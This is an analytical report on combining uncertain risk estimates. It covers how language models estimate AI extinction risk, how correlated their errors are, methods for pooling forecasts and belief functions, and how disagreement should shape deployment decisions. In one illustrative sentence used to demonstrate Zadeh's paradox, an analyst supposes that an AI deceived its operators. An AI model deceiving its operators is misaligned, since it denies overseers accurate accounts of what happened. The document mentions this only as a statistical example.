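|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5–15.8% | 0–70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The figures for the language models use each model's default setting and average its five answers.

Newer models agreed more closely but did not give higher estimates. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among those released later. Estimates rose with price, a rough stand-in for capability. For a typical model, the estimate was 7.0% at $0.03 per million tokens (short pieces of text) and 13.2% at $16.

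More reasoning barely changed the best estimates but widened the intervals. The upper end of the intervals was 2.7 percentage points higher at maximum effort than at medium effort. At default settings, 88% of answers listed loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

### Differences between models and between runs

Some of the 4.6-point spread is run-to-run variation. Kauk reports an intraclass correlation of 0.54 for a single run and 0.85 for the mean of five. These are the shares of the variance that come from lasting differences between models, so they allow a rough split:

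variance of the five-run means = 4.6² = 21.2

variance between models = 0.85 × 21.2 = 18.0, a standard deviation of 4.2 points

variance between runs = 18.0 × 0.46 ÷ 0.54 = 15.3, a standard deviation of 3.9 points

The split is approximate because the two figures cover different sets of answers. The 4.6-point spread describes 241 models at their default settings, while the intraclass correlation covers 648 combinations of model and reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once.

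If you asked one randomly chosen model once, the standard deviation of its answer would be about 5.8 points, the square root of 18.0 + 15.3. That is only a quarter of the spread among the researchers, who each answered once. Averaging five runs therefore does little to explain why the models' estimates vary so much less than the researchers'.

The intraclass correlation leaves out the uncertainty in each model's own 90% interval. It also cannot show whether the models share errors, because it would be the same if every answer were 20 points higher. Closer agreement between models would lower it if the variation between runs stayed the same. For example, if the standard deviation between models fell from 4.2 points to 2, the correlation for a single run would fall from 0.54 to about 0.21.

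| Part of the error | Typical size in Kauk's study | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Varies between runs of one model | 3.9 points | Averaging more runs |
| Differs from model to model | 4.2 points | Averaging more models |
| Shared by all the models | Unknown | Evidence from outside the models |

### The effective number of sources

Suppose n sources have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r. Averaging the sources multiplies the error variance of a single source by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Averaging m independent sources would multiply it by 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would be just as accurate:

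effective number of sources = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 241 sources and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent sources is 241/121, or about 2. Keeping only one model from each of the 33 developers would reduce it only to 33/17, or about 1.9. Adding more sources cannot raise the effective number above 1/r, where r is the correlation.

If the 241 models' errors were independent, the average of 10.2% would have a standard error of only 0.3 points, giving a 95% range of about 9.6% to 10.8% for the risk. Few people would believe a forecast of human extinction that precise. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the error the models share would typically be 4 or 5 points, about as large as the spread between their estimates. If the shared error were typically 20 points, the correlation would be 0.95, and the 241 models together would provide barely more information than one model.

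Kauk's data cannot distinguish these cases, because they cover one question whose answer nobody knows. To estimate r, researchers have to use questions with known answers and assume that the models' errors on those questions resemble their errors about AI risk.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of this agreement may arise because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This may help explain why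 the newer models in Kauk's study agreed more closely, and it means closer agreement is not in itself a sign of better judgement.

These agreement rates are not correlations, so they cannot go into the formula. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between models' errors directly. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer for each pair. The average correlation was 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes out of nine.

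All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right 91% of the time when all nine agreed and only 63% of the time when any model dissented.

Using models from different companies did not remove the correlation. The three most closely correlated pairs of models in Kohli's panel each paired models from different developers, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Panels of ten people drawn from the same annotators had an effective size of 4.0 to 5.8. However, some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a model counted as wrong may have preferred a reading that many people shared.

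In the closest test to risk forecasting, Spiro (2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*) asked three models for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. By the formula, this makes the three models equivalent to 1.2 independent sources. Spiro gives a figure of about 1.3, which is the limit for an unlimited number of such models.

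That correlation probably overstates how similar the models' reasoning is. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. When an unpredictable event happens, every forecaster's error shifts in the same direction, whatever their reasoning. If two people forecast fair coin tosses, and their forecasts scatter independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86 even though they share no information or method.

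A correlation also ignores any error that is the same on every question. All three of Spiro's models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A panel could therefore have a large effective number of sources and still give forecasts that are consistently too high.

### Whether combining them improves forecasts

Averaging several runs of one system removes some of its noise. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system built from language models, found that, on 1,610 questions, the average of ten runs was substantially more accurate than a single run. But repeated runs reveal little about what estimate a different model would give. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) estimates that a second answer from the same model adds only a fraction of the information that an answer from an equally skilled but less similar model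 would add.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested whether two weaker models can match a stronger one. They sorted 70 language-model forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions, and formed 1,121 pairs that excluded the best forecaster in the group. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

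A simple average matched or beat the group's best forecaster for only 6% of the pairs of models. When Peng and colleagues chose the weights using other questions with known answers, the figure was 28%. At least one pair succeeded in 11 of the 16 groups, but an analyst would not have known in advance which pair to choose. Combining three models raised the number of groups with a success to 12, and combining four or five brought it back to 11.

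The weights did not have to add up to one, so they could also lower forecasts that tended to be too high. But Peng and colleagues report that correcting each model separately cannot generally explain the improvement, which suggests that the models had some different information to combine.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for 15 models without internet access, tested on 94 questions that were settled after all the models' training data ended. The models' plain average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Using weights learned from earlier questions improved the score to 0.241, which was better than any single model's score but only slightly better than 0.25.

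The learned weights depended more on how independent a model's errors were than on how accurate it was. Nine of the 15 models got negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Douven found that a formula using only the difference between two models' forecasts scored 0.243. The formula only gives probabilities between 27% and 73%, so part of its success comes from avoiding confident mistakes. Douven had used about half of the 94 questions to find the formula.

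Assessors can weight models by how well they have judged their own uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) adapted a method for weighting human experts. Zheng and Zhang gave each model practice questions in a subject and recorded the probability it gave each right answer. A model that typically gave the right answer a probability of 0.8 got twice the weight of one that typically gave it 0.4. Bayesian model averaging would instead multiply the probabilities across questions, so after ten questions the better model would have about 1,000 times the weight.

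They then tested the weights on new exam questions, with these percentages of correct answers:

| Panel and exam | Best single model | Equal weights | Weights from practice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three similar models, easier exam | 93.8% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| Three similar models, harder exam | 87.8% | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| Seven mixed models, easier exam | 93.5% | 92.1% | 94.3% |
| Seven mixed models, harder exam | 88.0% | 83.8% | 87.8% |

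The weights helped most in the mixed panel, where equal weighting gave too much influence to weaker models. The weighted panel was only slightly more accurate than the best single model, but it made fewer confident mistakes. On the harder exam, it was wrong with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for the single model.

A combined forecast can also be less accurate than the best single model's. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which language models and people ranked business ventures before anyone knew how the ventures would perform. The combined rankings of all 20 language models and of the top three were both less accurate than the best model's ranking. In Kohli's tests, the best judge did about as well as the panel or better, but identifying that judge required knowing the right answers. Even weighting the judges by their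 known accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

All these methods use known outcomes to choose weights, so an analyst forecasting AI catastrophes would have to use weights based on exams, elections or sports. A model's record on those questions may be weak evidence of how well it estimates extinction risk.

### What the pattern of disagreement adds

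A three-to-two vote doesn't show whether the minority found a fact that the majority missed or just made a poor argument. *DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether the reasons behind a split help predict whether the majority is right.

Jiang had five copies of one language model answer 2,750 questions in different roles, such as devil's advocate and systematic verifier. When the copies disagreed, the same model scored features of the disagreement, including how much the two sides relied on the same evidence, how strong the minority's arguments were and how early the reasoning diverged. Jiang then used questions with known answers to turn these scores and the vote count into an estimate of the probability that the majority was right.

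The extra information improved the estimates modestly. With the vote count alone, a correct majority answer got a higher confidence score than an incorrect one 77% of the time. Adding the features raised this to 80%. The average gap between confidence and actual accuracy fell from 8.4 percentage points to 3.6, though part of that drop probably came from adjusting the estimates to known answers, a step not applied to the plain vote count. In one set of tests, how certain the wording of the majority's answers sounded improved the prediction more than any other feature apart from the vote.

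Jiang also tried teams that mixed two models. Members of these teams disagreed less often than the copies of one model did, but their vote counts were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The amount of disagreement is therefore a poor measure of a panel's diversity, and this applies to the simulated experts in SaferAI's cyber study too.

Discussion between models may help more when the models differ. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a study in which discussion improved the forecasts of groups of different models but not those of groups of copies of the same model.

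Kauk's models also produced explanations for their estimates, so researchers could check whether estimates of 5% and 15% came from different facts or from different weightings of the same facts. That would help explain why the estimates differed, but researchers would need outcomes to tell which was more accurate.

### An echo of human opinion, or new information?

There is a good case that the models mostly repeat what people have written. Kauk used the survey's exact wording, and the models' training data may have included both the question and the published results. The explanations in 18% of the answers mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. The models' median of 10% lies between the researchers' median of 5% and their mean of 16.2%, about where an average of published opinion might fall. Kauk concludes that the models probably did not make independent judgements and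 may convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people on the forecasting site Metaculus tended to overestimate the probability of the same kinds of events as language models did later. On technology questions, both overestimated by about 25 percentage points. The comparison covers only five subjects and 16 technology questions, but the result is what we would expect if the models had learned human biases from their training data.

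The main argument that these estimates contain new information is that they differ between models. If every model were repeating one published number, we would not expect more expensive models to give higher estimates. Kauk also cites evidence that language models can predict to some extent which questions they will answer correctly, so the more capable ones might have some information about what AI can do. However, more expensive models may also have learned more from writing about AI risk. Information about a model's own abilities is also of little use for predicting how much more powerful later systems will be, or how people will respond to them.

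For now, shared training data is the stronger explanation for the similar estimates. The models' answers still have some value, since an accurate summary of informed opinion contains whatever information those opinions were based on. But an analyst who already has the survey would count the same opinions twice by adding the models as separate experts.

The double counting can change an average substantially. Suppose ten human experts give an average risk of 20%, and an analyst adds estimates of 10% from each of 241 language models. Giving every source equal weight lowers the average to 10.4%. If the models together count as two sources, the average is 18.3%. Even two may be too many if the models learned their answers from the same ten experts.

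Researchers could test the two explanations by changing the question. In the survey, researchers who were asked about catastrophe from loss of control gave a higher median than those who were asked about AI catastrophe in general, which includes loss of control. If language models gave the same inconsistent answers when asked each question separately, they would probably be copying humans. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training data. If models trained that way still gave about 10%, and their estimates rose and fell with measured AI capabilities, the case for treating the models as a separate source would be stronger.

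## What if every model in the set is wrong?

If every model in a set shares a mistake, comparing or averaging the models will not reveal it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that when a model gives a very low chance of disaster, the chance that the model is wrong can matter more than the risk it calculates. Analysts can add a term for model error to their estimates, but they have little evidence for the numbers that go into it. Lohn's brief instead proposes reporting how much of a forecast rests on evidence and how much on ignorance.

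### The chance that the argument is flawed

A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full probability also has to cover the case in which it isn't:

risk = (risk if sound × chance that the argument is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose a model estimates the risk at one in a million. An analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument behind it is flawed, and that if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.99 in a million to the overall risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and 91% of it comes from the possible flaw.

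Lowering the modelled risk further would hardly change the total, since even a modelled risk of zero would leave 10 in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses an extreme case, the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is vastly larger.

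The correction usually raises very low estimates because almost any other value would be higher. It matters less for high estimates, and it can lower them. Suppose a model's estimate of the chance of losing control of AI is 13%, and there is a 20% chance that the model is flawed. If the risk is 5% when the model is flawed, the corrected estimate is 11.4%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The argument therefore applies mainly to reassuring figures, such as a claim that a safeguard fails less than once in a million uses.

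### Where the two extra numbers come from

Ord and colleagues distinguish three kinds of flaw. A calculation can contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. A model can leave something out. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. The underlying theory can also be inadequate. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay helps heat it.

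Comparing models would probably catch the units error, since another team would be unlikely to repeat it. The comparison would not have caught Kelvin's error, because every model of the time would have left out radioactive heat.

Ord and colleagues estimate how common flaws are by looking at error rates in other fields. One analysis suggests that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals get the dose of a drug wrong about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or transcription.

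Long arguments have more places to go wrong. One safety analysis of an earlier American collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk estimate.

These error rates are a poor guide to the chance of a *dangerous* flaw because they include minor slips, such as rounding errors, that rarely hide a catastrophe. If an analyst counts every slip as a flaw, flaws are common but the average risk given a flaw is tiny. Narrowing the definition to mistakes that could hide a disaster lowers the rate and raises the risk given a flaw. Combining the high rate from the broad definition with the high risk from the narrow one would exaggerate the total risk.

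Five years after the American collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the case for its safety. The case relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody could observe a history in which the Earth had been destroyed, so its survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea of the risk of disaster if a safety argument is flawed. For the Large Hadron Collider, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. To stay within that limit, the risk of disaster given a flawed argument would have to be below 0.15%, which they think would be bold to assume without further argument. But the lack of such an argument does not show that the risk is higher.

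The table shows how much the answer depends on the two inputs when the modelled risk is one in a million. Each entry is the total risk per million:

| Risk if flawed | 0.1% chance of a flaw | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 | 11 | 101 |
| 1 in 10 | 101 | 1,001 | 10,001 |

The highest total is about 10,000 times the lowest. The formula gives good reason to distrust a figure of one in a million, but it can't provide a reliable one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that decision-makers have to work with rough, contested expert judgements whenever doing nothing is a choice too.

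One objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper. If their method raises a risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million but has a 90% chance of being wrong, the estimate should still be about one in ten million, 100 times the original.

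### Harm from routes that nobody modelled

The total harm from a selected set of scenarios tends to be a lower bound, because it leaves out the harm from all the others. Suppose four modelled attack routes add up to $40 million of expected harm a year. The true total is $50 million if those routes account for 80% of it, and $200 million if they account for 20%. We can't tell from the four models which figure is closer.

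Jackson and colleagues report that no objective criteria exist for deciding when a set of scenarios is large enough. This is harder to judge for loss of control than for cyberattacks, because loss of control has no past cases to start from.

Analysts can make omissions less likely by searching systematically instead of starting from well-known scenarios. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and others in which assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and areas of impact. The assessors trace each possible harm forwards from the system and backwards from the damage.

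Two teams could also list routes to harm independently and use the overlap to estimate how many routes both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 routes, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes. If it also found half of all routes, there are 30 in total. The teams listed 25 different routes between them, so they missed five. Teams that have read the same reports will tend to miss the same routes, so this estimate will usually be too low. It also doesn't measure how much harm each route could do.

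### Making room for an unknown model

*Model uncertainty* warns that weighting several models may not be enough, because all of them may be inappropriate. An analyst can add a *catch-all hypothesis*, that none of the models is right, and give it its own weight and risk. In the three-source example, suppose the catch-all gets a weight of 10% and each source gets 30%. If the chance of failure under the catch-all is 0.5, the mean rises from 0.037 to 0.083.

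The catch-all is hard to update because it makes no definite predictions. Suppose the system completes 100 uses without a failure. If the catch-all means that every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, its weight falls from 10% to 0.3%. If it instead means that the system works perfectly under current conditions but will fail when they change, it predicts a clean record, and its weight rises from 10% to 21%.

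A *discrepancy term* keeps the model and adds an allowance for its error:

true value = model's estimate + discrepancy

In the University of Washington's temperature forecasts, the spread between the five runs implied a standard deviation of about 1.1°C, but accurate ranges needed a standard deviation of about 2.9°C. A discrepancy with a standard deviation of 2.7°C would account for the difference, since 1.1² + 2.7² is about 2.9².

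For tiny probabilities, it makes more sense to treat error as multiplying the estimate than as adding to it. Suppose the error in a one-in-a-million estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The median stays at one in a million, but the mean rises to about 14 in a million because the high values raise it more than the low values lower it. Weather forecasters can estimate the size of the error from their past forecasts, but for AI catastrophes it would be another guess.

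Analysts also need checks that can reject every model, because model weights only rank the models against one another. In the earlier example of 30 failures in 1,000 uses, Bayesian model averaging gave almost all the weight to the source that put the failure rate at 0.01. If that source were right, fewer than one in a million trials of 1,000 uses would produce 30 or more failures. The other two sources fit even worse, so the analyst should reject all three and look for another explanation.

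This check needs observed outcomes, and catastrophes are too rare to provide them. Ord and colleagues suggest testing whether a model correctly predicts smaller and more common disasters. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model with randomised trials, such as studies of how much an AI system helps novice hackers. A failed test of one part would cast doubt on every model that includes that part.

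Ord and colleagues also recommend independent replication and a red team that tries to demonstrate the danger. They praise a later analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for giving several arguments for safety. It argues that any black holes should decay at once, that they are unlikely to be dangerous even if they don't decay, and that dangerous ones would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

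In the one-in-a-million example, suppose we add a second argument that is sufficient on its own and has an independent 1% chance of being flawed. The total probability then falls from 11 in a million to 1.1 in a million. If the second argument instead has a 50% chance of being flawed when the first is, the total falls only to 6 in a million.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

Someone who accepts the 1% chance of a flaw but has no idea how high the risk is if there is one can say only that the total risk is between about one in a million and just over 1%. Giving a single figure requires guessing the risk if there is a flaw. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and that it won't.

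The answers give a triplet, [C, N, I], for certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. *Belief* is C, and *Plausibility* is 1 − N, which covers everything the evidence does not rule out. In the collider-style example, the triplet is roughly [0.000001, 0.99, 0.01], so Belief is one in a million and Plausibility is about 0.01.

Lohn explains the idea with the example of an 80% reliable witness who accuses a suspect. The accusation gives 80% Belief in the suspect's guilt but none in their innocence, because an unreliable accusation provides no information either way. The theory comes from the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer.

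The table returns to Lohn's hypothetical sceptics and concerned experts, whose probabilities differ 250-fold. The last column shows what happens if ignorance counts half for catastrophe and half against:

| Group and triplet | Belief | Plausibility | C/(C + N) | C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Concerned [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.0005 | 0.999 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

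The groups have equal Belief, and the 250-fold gap comes from the formula C/(C + N), which ignores I. Lohn gives this formula in a footnote that also describes ignorance as effectively a prior of 0.5. Another way to apply such a prior is to split the ignorance evenly, which reduces the gap to a factor of two. The example shows that equal Belief is possible, but depends on how people turn weak evidence into a probability.

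### Combining two experts

Lohn combines two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Multiplying their answers gives three amounts:

- Both expect catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both expect no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

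*Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. *Yager's rule* treats the conflict as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 0.03 and raises Plausibility to 0.32. Lohn also tries counting the rest of each expert's confidence as ignorance, and treating each expert as only 30% reliable:

| Treatment of the experts | Dempster: Belief, Plausibility | Yager: Belief, Plausibility |
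|---|---|---|
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | 0.042, 0.042 | 0.03, 0.32 |
| The rest is ignorance | 0.32, 1 | 0.32, 1 |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | 0.078, 0.58 | 0.076, 0.59 |

Dempster's rule gives 0.042, which is lower than either expert's estimate, because it treats their estimates of 15% and 20% as independent evidence against catastrophe. That is correct if each expert started from even odds. If both started at 1% and independent evidence raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, someone with all the evidence would estimate about 81%. Extremizing fails for rare events for the same reason.

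When the experts express no ignorance, Dempster's rule multiplies their probabilities and rescales the result. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) recommends multiplying when people have private information and using a geometric average when their information is shared. Lohn likewise suggests logarithmic pooling, which uses a geometric average, for experts who have read the same articles. For the two experts with 30% reliability, logarithmic pooling gives a Belief of 0.052, between their individual figures of 0.045 and 0.06.

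Lohn favours this pool partly for its *external Bayesianity*, which he says means that the order of combining experts does not matter. The term actually means that the order of pooling and updating does not matter, as Genest, McConway and Schervish define it in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (1986).

The order in which experts are combined in a logarithmic pool can change the pooled probability. With equal weights at each stage, pooling 0.001 with 0.01 and then pooling the result with 0.10 gives 0.018. Pooling 0.01 with 0.10 first and adding 0.001 last gives 0.006. Lohn's explanation is close to correct only if the last expert's opinion counts as new evidence that the others update on.

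### Objections to Belief and Plausibility

The results depend heavily on how we interpret the confidence an expert doesn't assign to catastrophe. If ten experts each assign 20% to catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives a Belief in catastrophe of about one in a million if the other 80% is evidence against it, and 0.89 if the 80% is ignorance. Treating the experts as independent widens this gap, because each one multiplies the effect.

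Lohn acknowledges that the rules can also produce paradoxes and cites Lotfi Zadeh, who published a well-known example. In an AI version, one analyst is 99% sure that an incident was deliberate misuse and 1% sure that it was an accident. Another is 99% sure that the AI deceived its operators and 1% sure that the incident was an accident. Combining their views with Dempster's rule makes an accident certain, because it is the only explanation that neither analyst ruled out. Multiplying ordinary probabilities would give the same answer, so the paradox is partly due to experts ruling out explanations completely. Yager's rule instead gives almost total ignorance about the cause.

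The computer scientist Judea Pearl raises more basic objections in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). He interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence *proves* a claim. Someone repairing a circuit usually wants to know how likely a part is to be faulty, not how likely it is that the evidence proves it faulty, and Pearl argues that decisions based on the second probability can be bad. Lohn quotes Pearl's praise for Belief and Plausibility as a "rich language" for describing evidence. In the next sentence, however, Pearl adds that the available methods for combining evidence cannot use this richness, and that simpler methods based on likelihoods challenge them.

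Even if experts agree on Belief and Plausibility, they may not know what to do. With a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32, a risk could be above or below a limit of 0.10. Strat (1990) notes in *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions* that Shafer's theory has no formal procedure for making decisions and that a further assumption is necessary.

The new quantities may also be harder to estimate. Lohn accepts that forecasters have more practice with probabilities, but he thinks it may sometimes be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claims are true. He mainly wants to communicate risk better, and his two extra questions can help with that without either combination rule.

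### Distributions and sets of probabilities

A Bayesian can express ignorance by giving a distribution over possible probabilities. Suppose one person's evidence is equivalent to 1 failure in 4 trials and another's to 100 failures in 400. Both put the chance of the next failure at 0.25. After one more failure, the first person's estimate rises to 0.40, while the second's barely changes. Their original distributions would show this difference in knowledge, which is lost if each person reports only 0.25.

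Lohn objects that a distribution imposes a shape that analysts can rarely justify. This is a real problem when they know almost nothing. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the mean is 0.5. If the distribution is instead uniform on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to one, the mean is 0.07. Either distribution could be used to represent ignorance, but the first gives a mean risk about seven times as high.

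An analyst who uses a *set of probabilities* doesn't have to choose a shape. For the sceptical and concerned groups, the analyst could report the range from 0.001 to 0.25 and update each value separately as evidence arrives. Sets can also represent some partial knowledge that Belief and Plausibility can't. For example, if two steps of an attack each have a 50% chance of success but nobody knows how they are linked, the chance that both succeed could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. Pearl shows that no assignment of Belief can represent this kind of partial knowledge exactly.

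However, a set can be too wide to learn from. An analyst who starts with every probability between 0 and 1 will still have that whole range after any finite amount of ordinary evidence, because some starting values are extreme enough to outweigh it. To learn anything, the analyst has to exclude some values at the outset, and the true risk may be among those excluded.

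## When should disagreement change a deployment decision?

If people use an AI system once and a failure would cause a fixed loss, the expected harm depends only on the average of the sources' failure probabilities. Disagreement around that average matters when people use the same system many times, when harm grows faster than the number of failures, or when a small trial could show which source is right. It also matters to anyone who wants to limit the worst plausible risk as well as the average risk.

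### A single use

Suppose a failure costs $1,000, and source k has weight wₖ and puts the chance of failure at pₖ. The expected loss from one use is

expected loss = Σ wₖ × pₖ × $1,000 = average probability × $1,000

In the three-source example, the average of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.10 is 0.037, so the expected loss is $37. It would also be $37 if all three estimates had been 0.037.

The average risk across models can be far higher than the risk under the models with most of the weight. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) imagined that 90% of newly certified airliner types have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but that the other 10% have a chance of 1 in 100. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new type would face a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight, nearly all of it from the possibility that the certifiers were wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable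 Doubt*, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima and argues, as Ord and colleagues do, that risk estimates should include this possibility.

### A hundred uses with the same unknown rate

Now suppose people use the system 100 times. Its true failure rate is unknown but the same for every use, and given that rate, each use fails or succeeds independently of the others. The table shows what each source implies and compares their average with a case in which all the sources agree on 0.037.

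| | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | Average of the three | All agree on 0.037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one | 0.10 | 0.63 | Over 0.999 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Chance of ten or more | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.004 |

The right method for finding the probability of at least one failure in 100 uses is to calculate 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ for each source's failure rate p and then average the results, which gives 0.58. Putting the average rate into the formula instead gives 1 − 0.963¹⁰⁰, or 0.98. That would be correct for 100 unrelated systems, each with its own unknown rate, because the good and bad ones would tend to balance out. With one system, all 100 uses have the same rate, so no failures and many failures are both more likely.

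The law of total variance shows how the disagreement builds up. For n uses at rate p, the number of failures has a mean of np and a variance of np(1 − p). The two parts of the variance are therefore

within-model part = n × average of p(1 − p) = 100 × 0.0336 = 3.4

between-model part = n² × variance of p = 10,000 × 0.0020 = 20.0

Disagreement between models accounts for 5.6% of the variance for a single use. Its share rises with more uses because the variance due to disagreement grows with the square of the number of uses, while the variance due to luck grows in proportion to that number. The two are about equal at 17 uses, and disagreement accounts for 86% of the variance at about 100 uses and 98% at 1,000.

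### Copies, and harm that grows faster than failures

Developers often run copies of one AI system for many customers at once. If they have underestimated its failure rate, they have underestimated it for every customer. Adding more copies does not reduce a developer's uncertainty the way covering many unrelated houses reduces an insurer's.

Whether disagreement raises the expected harm depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If each failure costs $1,000, the expected loss from 100 uses is $3,700 with or without disagreement. But ten failures may overwhelm a response team that can handle one. Suppose that k failures cost k² × $1,000, so that ten failures cost $100,000. The expected loss is then $1,000 times the average of k², which equals the variance of k plus the square of its mean. That is about $37,000 if the sources disagree and $17,000 if they all give a failure probability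 of 0.037.

Disagreement can also lower the expected loss. If a regulator would withdraw the system after the first failure, and later failures would add nothing to the loss, the expected loss depends only on the chance of at least one failure. That chance is 0.58 with disagreement and 0.98 without it, because one of the three sources implies that the system will probably complete 100 uses without failing.

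These figures still assume that uses fail independently of one another. Copies of a system may fail together, for example if someone discovers an attack that works on all of them. If either all 100 uses fail or none do, the expected number of failures remains 3.7, but the expected loss under the k² rule rises to $370,000.

### What a trial is worth

Disagreement also gives people a reason to gather evidence before committing. Suppose each use of the system brings in $20, and each failure again costs a flat $1,000. The company breaks even at a failure rate of 0.02. At the average rate of 0.037, it would lose $17 on each of 10,000 possible uses, so it should not release the system given what it knows now.

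Two of the three sources, however, put the failure rate below 0.02. The company could try the system 100 times and continue only if it fails at most three times. If the source that gives 0.10 is right, the system would pass this trial less than 1% of the time. It would pass 98% of the time if the rate is 0.01, and almost always if it is 0.001.

| Choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Release for all 10,000 uses | −$170,000 |
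| Never release | $0 |
| Try 100 uses, then decide | $91,000 |
| Learn the true rate before deciding | $97,000 |

The trial has an expected cost of only $1,700 and captures most of the value of knowing the true rate. If all the sources had been certain that the rate was 0.037, the trial would have cost the same, but no result would have changed the decision. Two companies with the same average forecast should therefore act differently if only one has sources that disagree.

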